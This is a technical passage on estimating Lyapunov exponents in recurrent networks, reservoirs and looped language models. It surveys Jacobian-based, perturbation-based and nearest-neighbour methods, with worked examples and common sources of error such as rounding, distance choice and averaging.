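Propagating one perturbation vector through a network takes roughly as much compute as one or two extra forward passes per step. Each matrix multiplication needs one extra multiplication for the perturbation, and each product of two changing quantities, as in attention, needs two. Computing one exponent is therefore feasible for any model that one can run. Computing k exponents requires k times as many extra passes, memory for k vectors of N numbers each, and on the order of N·k² operations for each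 factorization.

Suppose a looped model holds 1,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, so N is about 4.1 million. With 32-bit numbers, the memory required is roughly as follows, not counting the model itself.

| Exponents | Products per step | Operations per factorization | Memory for the vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 × 10⁶ | 16 MB |
| 100 | 100 | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 GB |
| All | 4.1 million | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 67 TB |

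Computing the full spectrum is infeasible for such a model, but the first hundred exponents can be computed with a lot of processing time. Researchers limit the computation even for much smaller networks. *On the relationship between equilibria and dynamics in large, random neuronal networks* (2025) reports the top 10% of exponents for networks of 2,000 units and full spectra only for 500 units. The top 10% was enough to estimate the attractor's dimension because the running sum of the exponents crossed zero within that range.

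The method is also sequential, since each factorization depends on the previous Q. Heinsen and Kozachkov (2025), in *Generalized Orders of Magnitude for Scalable, Parallel, High-Dynamic-Range Computation*, process all time steps in parallel. The grouping of factors doesn't change a matrix product, so a parallel computer can multiply neighbouring pairs of Jacobians simultaneously, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, combining 1,000 Jacobians in about ten rounds. As with the plain product, the numbers can overflow and the vectors can collapse onto one line. Heinsen and Kozachkov avoid overflow by storing the logarithms of the numbers, and whenever a group of vectors has nearly collapsed, they replace it with perpendicular vectors spanning the same subspace.

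Parallel estimates were accurate and orders of magnitude faster to compute than sequential ones on a collection of dynamical systems from several sciences. But the approach multiplies whole matrices, so it doesn't help when the Jacobian is too large to store.

### Networks driven by input

Most trained recurrent networks receive a new input at every step, such as the next character of a text. The update is then h(t+1) = f(h(t), x(t)), where h is the state and x the input, so the map from h(t) to h(t+1) changes with the input. The QR method still works if we differentiate f with respect to h alone. This amounts to comparing two copies of the network that start from slightly different states and receive the same inputs.

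For h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + x(t), the gap between the two copies halves at every step whatever the inputs are, so the exponent is ln 0.5. The effect of the starting state fades, but the network is still sensitive to its input. If one copy receives an input larger by 1 at one step, a gap of 1 opens immediately and then decays.

In a nonlinear network, the inputs also affect the exponent, because they move the units to points where their activation functions have different slopes. In the theory of random dynamical systems, if the inputs come from a random source whose statistics don't change over time, then under suitable conditions almost every input sequence gives the same exponents. These conditional exponents depend on both the network and the input distribution, so a network that is stable on English prose could be unstable on random characters.

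When the largest conditional exponent is negative and some further conditions hold, all starting states end up on one trajectory that depends only on the inputs. Engelken and colleagues add that the theorem behind this result gives no convergence time. If the transient is very long, the guarantee may have no practical value.

### The procedure of Vogt and colleagues

Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues adapted the QR method to trained, input-driven networks in *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (2020). They used LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that carry a memory called the cell state alongside the hidden state. One LSTM with 512 units predicted the next character of *War and Peace*, and another with 256 units predicted human movements from motion-capture data.

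For each of 10 input sequences from the test set, they set the hidden state to zero and Q to the identity matrix. They then ran the network for 100 steps with a QR factorization at every step, divided the summed logarithms by 100, and averaged the 10 spectra. This took about 4% as long as training the network. For the text model, it took as long as one pass through the training data, while training took an average of 26 passes to reach the lowest validation loss.

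The basic procedure has no warm-up. In an appendix, Vogt and colleagues compare it with warm-ups of 100 and 250 steps and find that the exponents change much less at the start of the measurement with a warm-up. They also suggest factorizing only every few steps, and estimate that this speeds up the calculation by a factor of nearly the number of steps between factorizations. The actual gain should be smaller, since the calculation still multiplies the vectors by the Jacobian at every step. Factorizing less often also creates a false plateau among the most negative exponents, but it hardly changes the first half of the spectrum.

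Any running average changes slowly once it contains many terms. The small changes in each exponent by step 100, presented as evidence of convergence, are therefore weaker evidence than they appear. In the hand calculation, the average after 100 steps is still 0.004 too low, yet the next step changes it by only 0.00004.

Averaging over 10 sequences reduces random scatter, but it doesn't remove the error they all share from starting with the same zero state and the same Q. Ten runs of 100 steps would leave the error in the hand calculation at 0.004, while one run of 1,000 steps would reduce it to 0.0004. Vogt and colleagues acknowledge that replacing a long run with many short ones assumes ergodicity and short transients.

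Their exponents also miss perturbations that travel through the cell state, because they differentiate the hidden state only with respect to the previous hidden state and treat the previous cell state as fixed. They mention that the cell state's additional variables could add another N exponents. In the gated model from *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab, 2021), two sets of gates have their own dynamics, so the full Jacobian covers 3N variables.

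### Checking convergence

Engelken and colleagues tested their spectra much more thoroughly, mostly on random networks of 1,000 units. They followed selected exponents in ten different networks over 10,000 time constants (a time constant is roughly how long a unit takes to respond). This let them distinguish noise due to the finite run, which shrinks as the run gets longer, from differences between random networks, which shrink only as the networks get larger.

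They also varied the interval between factorizations from 0.1 to 100 time constants. Long intervals flattened the spectrum, starting from its most negative end. With an interval of one time constant, the errors in the entropy rate and the attractor dimension were orders of magnitude smaller than the differences between networks. The spectrum didn't depend on the random vectors in the initial Q, and spot checks with higher-precision arithmetic showed no systematic change.

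These tests also work for a trained network, although "different networks" then means separate training runs. Other tests rely on the special structure of the original model. That model runs in continuous time, so one test was to shrink the time step and confirm that one exponent approached zero. In a continuous system that never comes to rest, a perturbation along the trajectory only shifts the motion slightly earlier or later, so it neither grows nor shrinks on average. The other tests were to check that the shape of the spectrum settled as the networks became larger, and to compare the largest exponent with a theoretical prediction for infinitely large random networks.

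There is usually no such prediction for a trained network. A practical substitute is to test the code first on a system with known exponents, such as Wilkinson's matrix. This catches mistakes in the factorization and bookkeeping, but it can't show whether the network's run was long enough.

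## How is an exponent estimated from sampled trajectories?

One can also estimate an exponent without derivatives, from the distances between sampled states. If the network can be restarted from a chosen state, one can start two runs close together and directly measure the growth rate of the distance between them. If only a recording of past states exists, one has to find close pairs in the recording, which may not contain any.

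### Running a perturbed copy

The simplest procedure fits a slope:

1. Run the network until it has settled, and save its state.
2. Start a second run from the saved state plus a small vector of length d(0) in a random direction.
3. Give both runs the same inputs and record the distance d(n) between their states after each step n.
4. Plot ln d(n) against n and fit a straight line to the part before saturation. The slope is the estimated exponent.

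Two runs of the logistic map at r = 4 start at 0.3 and 0.300001. The gap between them grows from 1 millionth to 4.4 millionths in two steps, shrinks to 1.3 millionths at the third, and reaches about 455 millionths after ten. The best-fit line through the logarithms of the eleven gaps has a slope of 0.65, while the true exponent is 0.69.

Ten steps are too few for an accurate long-run average, but the gap can't stay small for much longer. Wolf, Swift and colleagues (1985), in *Determining Lyapunov Exponents from a Time Series*, point out that the average may need hundreds of orbits to converge, and that two chaotic trajectories drift far apart well before then. Their distance then reflects how the attractor folds as well as how it stretches. One can avoid this by rescaling the gap:

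1. Start the second run at distance d(0) from the first, as before.
2. Advance both runs by m steps and measure the new distance d.
3. Add ln(d/d(0)) to a running total.
4. Move the second state along the line between the two until it is again at distance d(0) from the first, then return to step 2.
5. After K rounds, divide the total by K·m.

Rescaling keeps the direction of the gap, so this method is the same as multiplying a single vector by successive Jacobians, except that the gap is small but finite instead of infinitesimal. If d(0) = 10⁻⁸ and the exponent is 0.69, the gap grows about a thousandfold over ten steps between rescalings, to 10⁻⁵, which is still small.

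Rescaling is better for long-run exponents, including negative ones, because without it a shrinking gap soon falls below numerical precision. Slope fitting is better for short runs and also shows whether the growth is exponential, whereas rescaling returns a single number regardless of how the gap grows.

### Averaging over directions

A single random direction gives a noisy estimate. If one direction dominates the stretching in a high-dimensional state, the logarithm of the size of a random perturbation's component along it has a standard deviation of about 1.1. Over ten steps, this adds an error of about 0.11 to the estimated growth rate per step. Averaging the logarithms over 25 directions reduces the error to about 0.02.

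Fitting the slope after the first few steps largely avoids this error, even with one direction, because the initial component shifts the curve up or down without changing its slope. Using several directions is therefore most useful when the run is too short to discard those steps.

It is better to average the logarithms of the distances than the distances themselves, because a few pairs of trajectories with large growth can dominate an average distance. In the logistic map at r = 4, the average stretch in one step is 8/π ≈ 2.55. The logarithm of that average is 0.93, well above the exponent of 0.69.

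Muruganantham, Velichko and Rajendran (2025), in *Local Lyapunov Analysis via Micro-Ensembles*, used ensembles of perturbed runs to estimate exponents for a small associative-memory network whose recorded state has eight numbers. They started at least five runs from each of 200 states along a trajectory, averaged the logarithms of the distances and fitted a line to the averages. If fitting two line segments instead reduced the error by at least 10%, they used the slope of the earlier segment. The estimates oscillated between about 4.5 and 16 per unit of time.

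The estimate depends heavily on which segment of the curve is fitted. In the distances Muruganantham and colleagues list for one of these states, the average rises from 0.053 at the start to 0.42 after four steps, 0.93 after eight and 1.72 after twelve. The logarithm of the distance rises at a rate of about 11 per unit of time between steps 1 and 4, but only about 3 between steps 8 and 12. They describe their perturbations as being of order 0.001, about fifty times smaller than the first distance they list. Starting that close would have given a much longer segment to fit before the curve flattened.

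### Delay embedding

Without the option of a second run, one first has to make sure that the recording identifies the state. Suppose it contains a single number s(n) for each step. Delay embedding fills in the missing information with earlier values of the same number, using the vector

(s(n), s(n − τ), …, s(n − (m − 1)τ)),

where τ is the delay and m is the embedding dimension.

The Hénon map shows why a recording of one variable can be enough. It updates two numbers by x(n+1) = 1 − 1.4x(n)² + y(n) and y(n+1) = 0.3x(n). Since y(n) equals 0.3x(n−1), the pair (x(n), x(n−1)) determines the full state. Wolf and colleagues give the map's exponents as 0.603 and −2.34 bits per step, using base-2 logarithms. Multiplying by ln 2 gives 0.42 and −1.62 in the natural-logarithm units used here.

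In the general case, Takens' theorem relates a long enough delay vector of almost any single measurement to the original state by a smooth, invertible change of coordinates (Williams, Kutz and Manohar, 2026, *Replicating chaotic dynamics from sparse sensors with recurrent latent states*). Long-run exponents don't change under such a transformation, so the delay vectors have the same exponents as the original system on its attractor. An embedding dimension greater than twice the attractor's dimension is enough, though a smaller one often works.

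The embedding is unnecessary if the recording contains the network's complete state, but the methods below still assume that the same rule applies at every step. In a network that receives inputs, two similar states from different times usually receive different inputs next, which partly causes the gap between them to grow. The result is therefore not the conditional exponent, which compares two runs with the same inputs.

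### Nearest-neighbour methods

All of these methods look for two similar states from different times and follow both forward through the recording.

Wolf and colleagues' method follows one pair of nearby recorded states at a time. When the gap between them becomes too large, the method adds the logarithm of the gap's growth factor to a total and replaces the neighbour with another recorded state that is closer to the current state and lies in roughly the same direction from it as the old neighbour. This only approximates the rescaling of a perturbed run, because the recording rarely contains a state in exactly the right place.

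The method of Rosenstein, Collins and De Luca (1993), in *A practical method for calculating largest Lyapunov exponents from small data sets*, needs no replacements:

1. For every recorded state, find the nearest other state, ignoring those close in time.
2. Measure the distance between the two trajectories after k = 0, 1, 2, … further steps.
3. For each k, average the logarithms of the distances over all pairs.
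4. Fit a line to the straight part of the resulting curve.

Rosenstein and colleagues' method uses all the available data, and they report that it is robust to changes in embedding dimension, delay, noise level and recording length.

Holger Kantz published a similar method in 1994. For each reference state, it finds all neighbours within a chosen radius, averages their distances after k steps, and takes the logarithm of that average. It then averages the logarithms over the reference states. If the exponent is genuine, the slope should be about the same across several radii and embedding dimensions. *Utilizing Lyapunov Exponents in Designing Deep Neural Networks* (Mittra, 2024) combines Kantz's average over neighbours with Wolf's running total and applies the result to the changing weights of small networks during training. Its exponents therefore describe the training process, not the computation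 of a trained network.

Ignoring states close in time matters most when the state changes slowly, because the nearest neighbour is then usually the state just before or after the current one. These two states follow the same trajectory one step apart, so the distance between them doesn't grow on average and the estimate is near zero. To avoid this, Rosenstein and colleagues exclude neighbours within about one average period of the motion.

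The curve of averaged logarithms is often irregular at first, while the gaps between neighbouring states turn towards the fastest-growing direction. It should then straighten and finally level off. Least squares gives a slope for any curve, so it helps to plot the slope between successive points and look for a range where it stays constant. Pure noise has no such range, because neighbouring states jump to a typical distance apart in a single step.

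Negative exponents are much harder to recover from a recording. Wolf and colleagues explain that data taken after the transients have died out may contain no usable information about how perturbations decay back to the attractor. In the extreme case, the network has settled at a fixed point and every recorded state is the same.

### How much data an exponent needs

Eckmann and Ruelle (1992), in *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems*, derived a minimum amount of data from a simple count. Suppose N recorded states are spread over an attractor of dimension D and diameter L. A ball of radius r around one of them contains roughly N(r/L)^D states. To find even one neighbour within r, one therefore needs

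N > (L/r)^D, or equivalently ln N > D ln(L/r).

The gap must start well below the size of the attractor if it is to grow exponentially for a while, so r should be at most about a tenth of L. This requires N > 10^D.

Wolf and colleagues give a dimension of 2.07 for the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection. Williams and colleagues study the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaos in space and time. Its attractor has a dimension of about 5.2 on a domain of length 22 and about 9.9 on a domain of length 44.

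| System | Dimension | States for r = L/10 | States for r = L/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 2.07 | 120 | 14,000 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, length 22 | 5.24 | 170,000 | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, length 44 | 9.92 | 8 × 10⁹ | 7 × 10¹⁹ |

These are lower limits, since they provide only one neighbour per state on average. Doubling the length of the domain multiplies the first requirement by about 50,000. 10,000 recorded states are too few for any attractor with a dimension above 4.

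Estimating the attractor's dimension D takes less data than estimating an exponent, because the usual method counts all close pairs of states in the recording. A recording of N states has about N²/2 pairs, so N only has to exceed about 10^(D/2). Estimating an exponent takes roughly 10^D states, because it requires a close neighbour for each state.

### States with thousands of numbers

The formula uses the attractor's dimension, not the number of entries in the state. If a network with 4,096 entries in its state settles onto a two-dimensional attractor, a few thousand recorded states may be enough.

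If the states vary independently in all 4,096 directions, however, none of them has a near neighbour. The distance between two random states combines so many independent differences that it hardly varies. For normally distributed entries, its standard deviation is only about 1% of its average, and among 10,000 such states, the nearest neighbour of a given state is only about 4% closer than an average state. The distance between neighbours can therefore grow very little, and the fitted slope is close to zero whatever the true exponent is.

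Keeping only a few principal components, the directions in which the states vary most, may not help, because two states can be close in those components and far apart in the others. If the discarded components affect the next step, these false neighbours separate immediately, and the estimate can be much too high.

### Fitting a model and differentiating it

A third approach is to fit a smooth model that predicts the next state from the current one, calculate the model's Jacobian at each recorded state, and apply the QR method to these Jacobians. Ellner, Gallant and colleagues (1991), in *Convergence Rates and Data Requirements for Jacobian-Based Estimates of Lyapunov Exponents*, fitted the model with nonparametric regression, which doesn't assume a particular formula for it. They proved that their estimate of the largest exponent converges to the true value for a finite-dimensional system,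 even if random perturbations are added at each step.

A fitted model can interpolate between states that are too far apart to serve as neighbours, and it gives a full spectrum of exponents. But it can also have exponents that the original system lacks, even when its forecasts are accurate.

For example, suppose we fit the logistic map at r = 4 using two successive values, a = x(n) and b = x(n−1). In the data, a always equals 4b(1 − b). The model

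x(n+1) = 4a(1 − a) + c·(a − 4b(1 − b))

therefore predicts every recorded value perfectly for any constant c. If a perturbation makes a differ from 4b(1 − b) by a small amount e, the difference after the next step is c·e. The model's exponents are thus ln 2 and ln |c|. With c = 3, the larger one is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, which has nothing to do with the logistic map.

The data can't determine c because they contain no states off the curve a = 4b(1 − b). The fitting method sets its value instead, for example through a penalty on large weights. If |c| > 1, the model also fails when it runs on its own predictions, because any rounding error pushes it away from the curve.

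### Spurious exponents in reservoirs

A reservoir computer has the same problem on a larger scale. After training it to predict the next observation, one can feed its predictions back in as inputs so that it runs by itself. A reservoir with 300 units then has 300 exponents, even if the system it imitates has only three.

In *Slow-spectrum preshaping for reservoir computing*, Oishi, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) measured how often this leads to wrong exponents. They trained reservoirs of 300 units on 2,000 steps of the Lorenz system, giving them only one of its three variables. The system's true exponents are 0.91, 0 and −14.57 per unit of time. The reservoir's first three exponents should match these. The other 297, which measure how fast perturbations off the reconstructed attractor decay, should be lower still.

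In a first test of 20 standard reservoirs, the second exponent was within 0.1 of its true value of zero in only three, and it was often large and positive. Yet the same reservoirs predicted the observed variable well, for an average of 5.1 Lyapunov times (one Lyapunov time is the inverse of the largest exponent). In a larger test with five settings for the strength of the internal connections, the second exponent was close enough in 16 of 100 reservoirs, none of them at the two weakest settings.

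Oishi and colleagues explain that feeding the predictions back into the reservoir changes its effective connections, which can make some perturbations off the attractor decay slowly or even grow. They calculated the exponents along states that the reservoir visited while it received real data, so the spurious exponents appear even though the trajectory is correct, as in the logistic example.

To fix this, they choose the input weights so that training can alter only three eigenvalues of the effective connections, and they set two of those in advance to values that let the reservoir remember past observations. With this design, the second exponent was within 0.1 of zero in 467 of 600 reservoirs, and in 396 of those the third was also within 3 of its true value. Restricting the input weights without adding the memory failed badly.

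Forecasting skill was a poor indicator of these differences. In the first test, the new design forecast accurately for 4.5 Lyapunov times on average, slightly less than the standard design, although it got the second exponent right in 16 of 20 cases. It was wrong in the other four, even though the system has only three variables.

Williams and colleagues had more success with a harder system, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation on two domains of different lengths. They sampled its solutions at 25 of 128 grid points and used a recurrent network to compress each window of 60 successive measurements into 8 numbers for the shorter domain and 18 for the longer one. They then trained a reservoir to model how these numbers change. The reservoir's leading exponents closely matched the true ones. Its estimated attractor dimension was 5.25 on the shorter domain, where the true value is 5.24, and 10.25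 on the longer one, where the true value is 9.92.

Training the compressing network required recordings of all 128 points, so the test did not use partial data alone. Following earlier work, Williams and colleagues also added an extra zero exponent to the reservoir's spectra before comparing them with the true spectra. Someone studying an unknown system would not know how many zeros to add.

Someone who has only sampled trajectories can't compare the estimated exponents with the true ones, but can refit the model with different random connections and embedding dimensions, and distrust any exponent that changes. This check would have flagged the standard reservoirs of Oishi and colleagues, whose exponents varied widely between random initializations with identical settings. Agreement between refits is weaker evidence, because a fitting method can produce the same wrong value of c every time.

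## What makes an estimate for a network unreliable?

Even a correct implementation of these methods can give a misleading exponent for a network. Low-precision arithmetic can erase a small perturbation or introduce new differences. The result also depends on how one measures distance, averages over runs and chooses the state. Simple checks can detect most of these problems.

### Rounding and saturation

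The gap between two runs grows exponentially only while it is well above the rounding errors and well below the size of the region that contains the states. The rounding floor is the smallest gap that the arithmetic can resolve. By the prediction-horizon formula, a gap that starts there saturates after about

ln(saturation distance / rounding floor)/λ steps.

With an exponent of 0.3 per step and a saturation distance of 1, a floor of 0.001 leaves about 23 usable steps, while a floor of 10⁻¹² leaves about 92.

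The estimated exponent is too small if the fit includes steps after the gap has stopped growing. In the first example, the gap grows by a factor of 1,000 in total, so dividing the natural logarithm of that growth by 100 steps gives 0.07 instead of 0.3. To avoid this problem, the definition takes the limit of an infinitely small perturbation before the limit of an infinitely long run, an order that Engelken and colleagues stress. If the limits were reversed, even a chaotic network with bounded states would have an exponent of zero.

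Language models often run in 16-bit arithmetic, which limits how small a difference can be measured. Jaca and colleagues used FP16, a format in which neighbouring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart. As they shrank the perturbation to a token's vector, the difference in later layers shrank in proportion until it reached about 0.0005, then stopped shrinking. A distance that starts at 0.0005 and saturates at 1 can grow only 2,000-fold, which takes about 25 steps at an exponent of 0.3.

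Their text-generation runs started from perturbations of length 0.00035 or 0.0004. These numbers are smaller than the floor, but the two aren't directly comparable because the perturbations were measured in the input embeddings and the floor applies to activations inside the network. Jaca and colleagues report that the response at these sizes was still linear.

The floor also limits measurements of negative exponents. In Huginn, a looped language model whose state approaches a fixed point, the attention keys (vectors that help each token find relevant earlier tokens) change less with each loop. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that this relative change fell from 0.54 to 0.014. Rounding to BF16, another 16-bit format, changes a vector by roughly 0.002 of its length, so in that format the change between loops could shrink only about sevenfold more before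 rounding errors hid it.

### Growth that comes from rounding

Rounding can also make a stable network look chaotic. Suppose one rescales the gap between two runs to ε after every step, and rounding adds independent noise of relative size σ to both runs. In a simple model from Jones, the measured exponent is then about

max{λ, ln(√2 σ/ε)}.

If ε is smaller than the noise, the two states are about √2 σ apart after one step whatever the network does, and the calculation counts this as growth. For a true exponent of −0.5 and noise of 0.001, the model gives:

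| Distance after rescaling | Measured exponent |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | +2.65 |
| 0.001 | +0.35 |
| 0.01 | −0.50 |

Changing ε tests whether an exponent is genuine. A genuine exponent stays the same, while a spurious one rises by 1 each time ε shrinks by a factor of e. Jones calls the model a heuristic because rounding can also suppress separation or push a trajectory towards a different attractor. He therefore also compares the results with exponents from automatic differentiation.

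Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, give an example from Llama 3.1 8B in 32-bit arithmetic. They shifted the input embedding for "The capital of France is" by a small amount. The final hidden state changed by more than 900 times the size of the shift, even though the largest singular value of the Jacobian was 615, which means that an infinitesimal perturbation could grow by a factor of at most 615.

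To remove the rounding noise, they added the same small random shifts to the original and perturbed inputs and averaged the outputs. The estimate fell to about 600 with 10 samples and was stable by 100 samples.

Even smaller perturbations gave apparent stretches of more than a million. A stretch of 615 over Llama's 32 layers corresponds to an FTLE of 0.20 per layer, and a stretch of a million corresponds to 0.43. For shifts of 10⁻¹⁰, the response was also nearly the same in every direction, although the singular values ranged from 615 to almost zero. A derivative can't produce this pattern, so the growth must come from rounding. Islam and colleagues call this regime chaotic. This regime matters for reproducibility, but the stretches measured there are of little use for estimating the Lyapunov exponents of the underlying map.

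### Distances that double the rate

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle θ between two vectors. For small angles it is about θ²/2, so a line fitted to its logarithm has twice the slope of one fitted to the logarithm of the angle or of the Euclidean distance between the normalized vectors.

Jaca and colleagues fitted their exponents to cosine distances. They note that cosine and Euclidean distances give qualitatively similar results for normalized vectors. This is true of the shape of the curves, but readers need to halve the fitted rates before comparing them with Euclidean rates.

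Cosine distance loses precision when the angle between two vectors is small. The 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so subtracting the cosine from 1 can't resolve angles much below 0.0003 radians. In FP16 the limit is about 0.03 radians. Scaling both vectors to length 1 and measuring the length of their difference avoids this problem.

The same factor of two appears with other squared quantities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, normally grows as the square of a small change. The expansion factor Jaca and colleagues calculate for feed-forward layers is an average squared stretch, so its logarithm also needs halving. One formula in Kuehn and Wöhrer takes the logarithm of the squared largest singular value without halving it, which gives twice the exponent of their main definition. Their definition for discrete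 computation correctly uses the singular value itself.

### The order of averaging

Suppose each step multiplies a perturbation by 3 or by 0.25 with equal probability. The average logarithm of the factor is (ln 3 + ln 0.25)/2 ≈ −0.14, so perturbations typically shrink. But the average factor is 1.625, and its logarithm is about +0.49. Averaging before taking the logarithm gave too high a value for the logistic map, and here it also gives the wrong sign.

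After 100 steps, the median perturbation is almost 2 million times smaller than at the start, but the theoretical average is about 10²¹ times larger. That average comes almost entirely from runs in which about 92 of the 100 steps stretch the perturbation by a factor of 3, and fewer than one run in 10¹⁸ has that many. No sample of realistic size contains such a run, so a sample's average depends on its few largest perturbations and doesn't stabilize as more runs are added.

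Islam and colleagues found a similar gap between typical and average sensitivity. They moved the input of Llama 3.1 8B in tiny steps and divided each change in the output by the size of the step. For 100 prompts from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the median ratio was exactly zero and the mean was 8.8 million. Most steps were too small to change the 32-bit output, but a few made it jump, and dividing even a small jump by a tiny step gives a very large ratio.

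A single zero also makes the average logarithm minus infinity. Leaving zeros out makes the network look less stable than it is, so the fraction of zeros needs reporting separately. If the average logarithm and the logarithm of the average have different signs for the remaining runs, a minority of runs or steps produces the growth. The Lyapunov exponent is the average logarithm, but the logarithm of the average may matter more to someone worried about rare, large errors.

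### Upper bounds

The largest singular value of a single Jacobian is easy to calculate, and the average of its logarithm along a trajectory is an upper bound on the largest exponent. This bound is often very loose because the directions of greatest stretching rarely line up from one step to the next, as in the layers of the Pythia models.

Jones calculated this bound for his feedback loop at many combinations of temperature and steering (a vector added inside the network). The median bound was 2.98 per step where the loop was chaotic and 2.57 where it was periodic, so a positive bound was not evidence of chaos. The median exponent in the chaotic cases was only 0.30.

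The bound gets tighter if one multiplies several consecutive Jacobians before taking the largest singular value. Jones tested this at 24 settings. In the chaotic ones, the bound's median excess over the exponent fell from 2.72 for single steps to 0.32 for blocks of eight and 0.036 for a block of 32. The bound had the correct sign in 13 of the 24 settings for single steps and in 22 for blocks of 16.

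*Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) gives an example with a loop of eight numbers. A worst-case bound guarantees that the loop converges if a gain parameter is below 0.117, but the loop also converged at gains up to 0.25 and wandered only at gains of 0.30 and above. The bound is stricter than necessary because it assumes that tanh always has its maximum slope of 1, while the slope near the fixed point is lower.

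### Kinks and jumps

ReLU, a common activation function, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and the Jacobian contains only the slope at the current state. Suppose a unit computes 5·max(0, x) and x is −0.001. The slope there is zero, so an infinitesimal perturbation disappears. But adding 0.01 to x raises the output from 0 to 0.045, which is 4.5 times the perturbation. Subtracting 0.01 leaves the output at 0.

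In a wide network, a small perturbation nearly always pushes some ReLU units across the kink at zero. If 10,000 units have normally distributed inputs with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, moving every input up or down by 0.001 switches about four of them on or off. This usually matters little, because the function is continuous and each of these units changes its output by at most 0.001. The finite-perturbation estimate should approach the Jacobian-based one as the perturbation shrinks, until rounding error dominates.

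A discontinuity in the map is a more serious problem. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few of their many subnetworks, and Jones points out that the map can jump when a small change in the state alters this routing. The Jacobian describes only the current route, so it does not capture the jump. In text generation, choosing the next token causes a similar jump.

### Directions that normalization erases

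RMSNorm, a standard layer in language models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. It gives the same result for (3, 4) and (6, 8), so it erases any perturbation that changes only the vector's length. LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average entry, also erases any perturbation that adds the same amount to every entry.

If a loop normalizes its whole state at every pass, one of its exponents is minus infinity, or would be without the small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. The computed value may instead be a large negative number that only reflects rounding errors, such as −37 per step in 64-bit arithmetic.

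In most transformers, however, the change in length survives outside the normalization layer, because each block normalizes a copy of the vector, computes an update from the copy and adds the update to the original. For example, (1, 0) and (2, 0) have a cosine distance of zero and the same normalized copy, so they receive the same update. If that update is (0, 1), the results are (1, 1) and (2, 1), which are about 18° apart. Someone who measured only cosine distances would miss the original difference and see one appear after the update. Measuring the state that the next step receives, before any normalization inside that step, avoids this error.

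### An incomplete state

The state has to include everything from the past that affects the next step. When a transformer generates text, the state includes the cached attention keys and values of all earlier tokens as well as the newest token's vector.

Suppose each new number in a sequence is twice the number ten places before it. If we perturb one number, the next nine are unaffected, and then the difference reappears at twice the size. The state consists of the last ten numbers, and the exponent is (ln 2)/10 ≈ 0.07. Someone who watched only the newest number for five steps would wrongly conclude that the perturbation had died out.

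Jaca and colleagues saw something similar in a small reasoning model. After they perturbed the prompt, the distance between the newest token's vectors in the original and perturbed runs could shrink at first, which gave a negative finite-time exponent. But the perturbation remained in the context and later changed the text. They conclude that the newest vector is only a projection of the full state, so they compare windows of 16 tokens.

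Averaging the distance over a window can make a sudden jump look like gradual growth. If the distance jumps from 0 to 1 in a single step, its average over 16 steps rises from 1/16 to 1 over the next 15 steps. The logarithm of that average has a mean slope of 0.18 per step, compared with 0.11 for a window of 32 steps. A growth rate that depends on the window's length like this is an artefact of the averaging. Jaca and colleagues say their results were robust to windows of 8 and 32 tokens, but also that the exponential curves usually fitted poorly.

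Restarting the network from a saved state tests whether that state is complete. If it is, the run given the same later inputs continues as before, apart from rounding errors. An LSTM restarted from its hidden state alone fails this test because the cell state is missing.

### Warm-up and long transients

Discarding the start of a run is right for estimating a long-run exponent, but the discarded steps may be the ones of interest. In *Stability and Geometry of Attractors in Neural Cellular Automata*, Kvalsund and Stovold (2026) studied grids of cells that all use the same small network to update themselves from their neighbours. They trained three such networks to grow a picture of a gecko from a seed. In the run they describe in most detail, the picture was complete after about 60 steps, but they computed their exponents over 10,000 steps, after discarding a warm-up of 4,000. These exponents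 describe the stability of the finished picture, not whether a disturbance during the first 60 steps would spoil its growth.

*Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (2026) uses the fast Lyapunov indicator, which is designed for transients. At each loop, the indicator compares the answers decoded from neighbouring starting states, and it keeps the largest distance between them. It can be large even if all the trajectories later reach the same solution. A long-run exponent measured after the trajectories had settled would miss this temporary separation.

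A warm-up can also be too short. Jones usually discarded 300 steps and measured the next 300. He then took two samples of 192 settings that he had labelled chaotic and continued the runs for 100,000 steps. After long transients, 16 settings in one sample and 49 in the other settled into a repeating cycle, the last of them after 97,500 steps.

Exponents near zero are especially hard to interpret after a finite run. Kvalsund and Stovold found largest exponents of −0.005 and −0.009 per step in two of the networks they trained, but the states kept oscillating for 60,000 steps with no sign of decay. They suspect that the true values are zero and that numerical error explains the difference. They may be right, but these networks advance in discrete steps, and such systems can have a stable cycle with a negative exponent, as the logistic map does just above r = 3. A longer run would help, because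 the estimate should move towards zero if the true exponent is zero and stay about the same if it is negative.

### More loops than in training

*Looped Latent Attention* (2026) reports four loops for a looped language model called Ouro and up to 32 for Huginn. Either model can easily run for 1,000 loops, but training did not directly encourage the later states to behave well. An exponent estimated over such a long run may describe the map accurately but be irrelevant to how the model finds its answers.

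Extrapolating from a short run is also risky. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) reports a perturbation ratio of 1.067 for a recurrent language model that applies its block eight times. If this is the growth per application, a perturbation grows about 1.7-fold over the eight applications and would grow about 650-fold over 100 at the same rate. There is little reason to expect the rate to stay the same, because the model had not reached a steady regime. The size of its updates relative to its state fluctuated between 0.26 and 0.52 during the eight applications.

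I would therefore treat the finite-time exponent at the trained number of loops as the main result for such a model. A plot of the exponent against the number of loops can also show what happens beyond that number, as long as the trained number is marked.

### Variation across inputs

The average exponent over many prompts can be negative even when some prompts have a positive one. If 90% of prompts have an exponent of −0.2 and the rest have one of +0.5, the average is −0.13. A random sample of eight prompts has a 43% chance of including none with a positive exponent. With 100 prompts, the chance is about 1 in 40,000.

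An estimate can also depend on the starting state. When Jones repeated one scan from different starting states, he found two families of repeating text that coexisted at 9,675 of 49,152 settings. A run from his standard starting state reaches only one of them at each setting.

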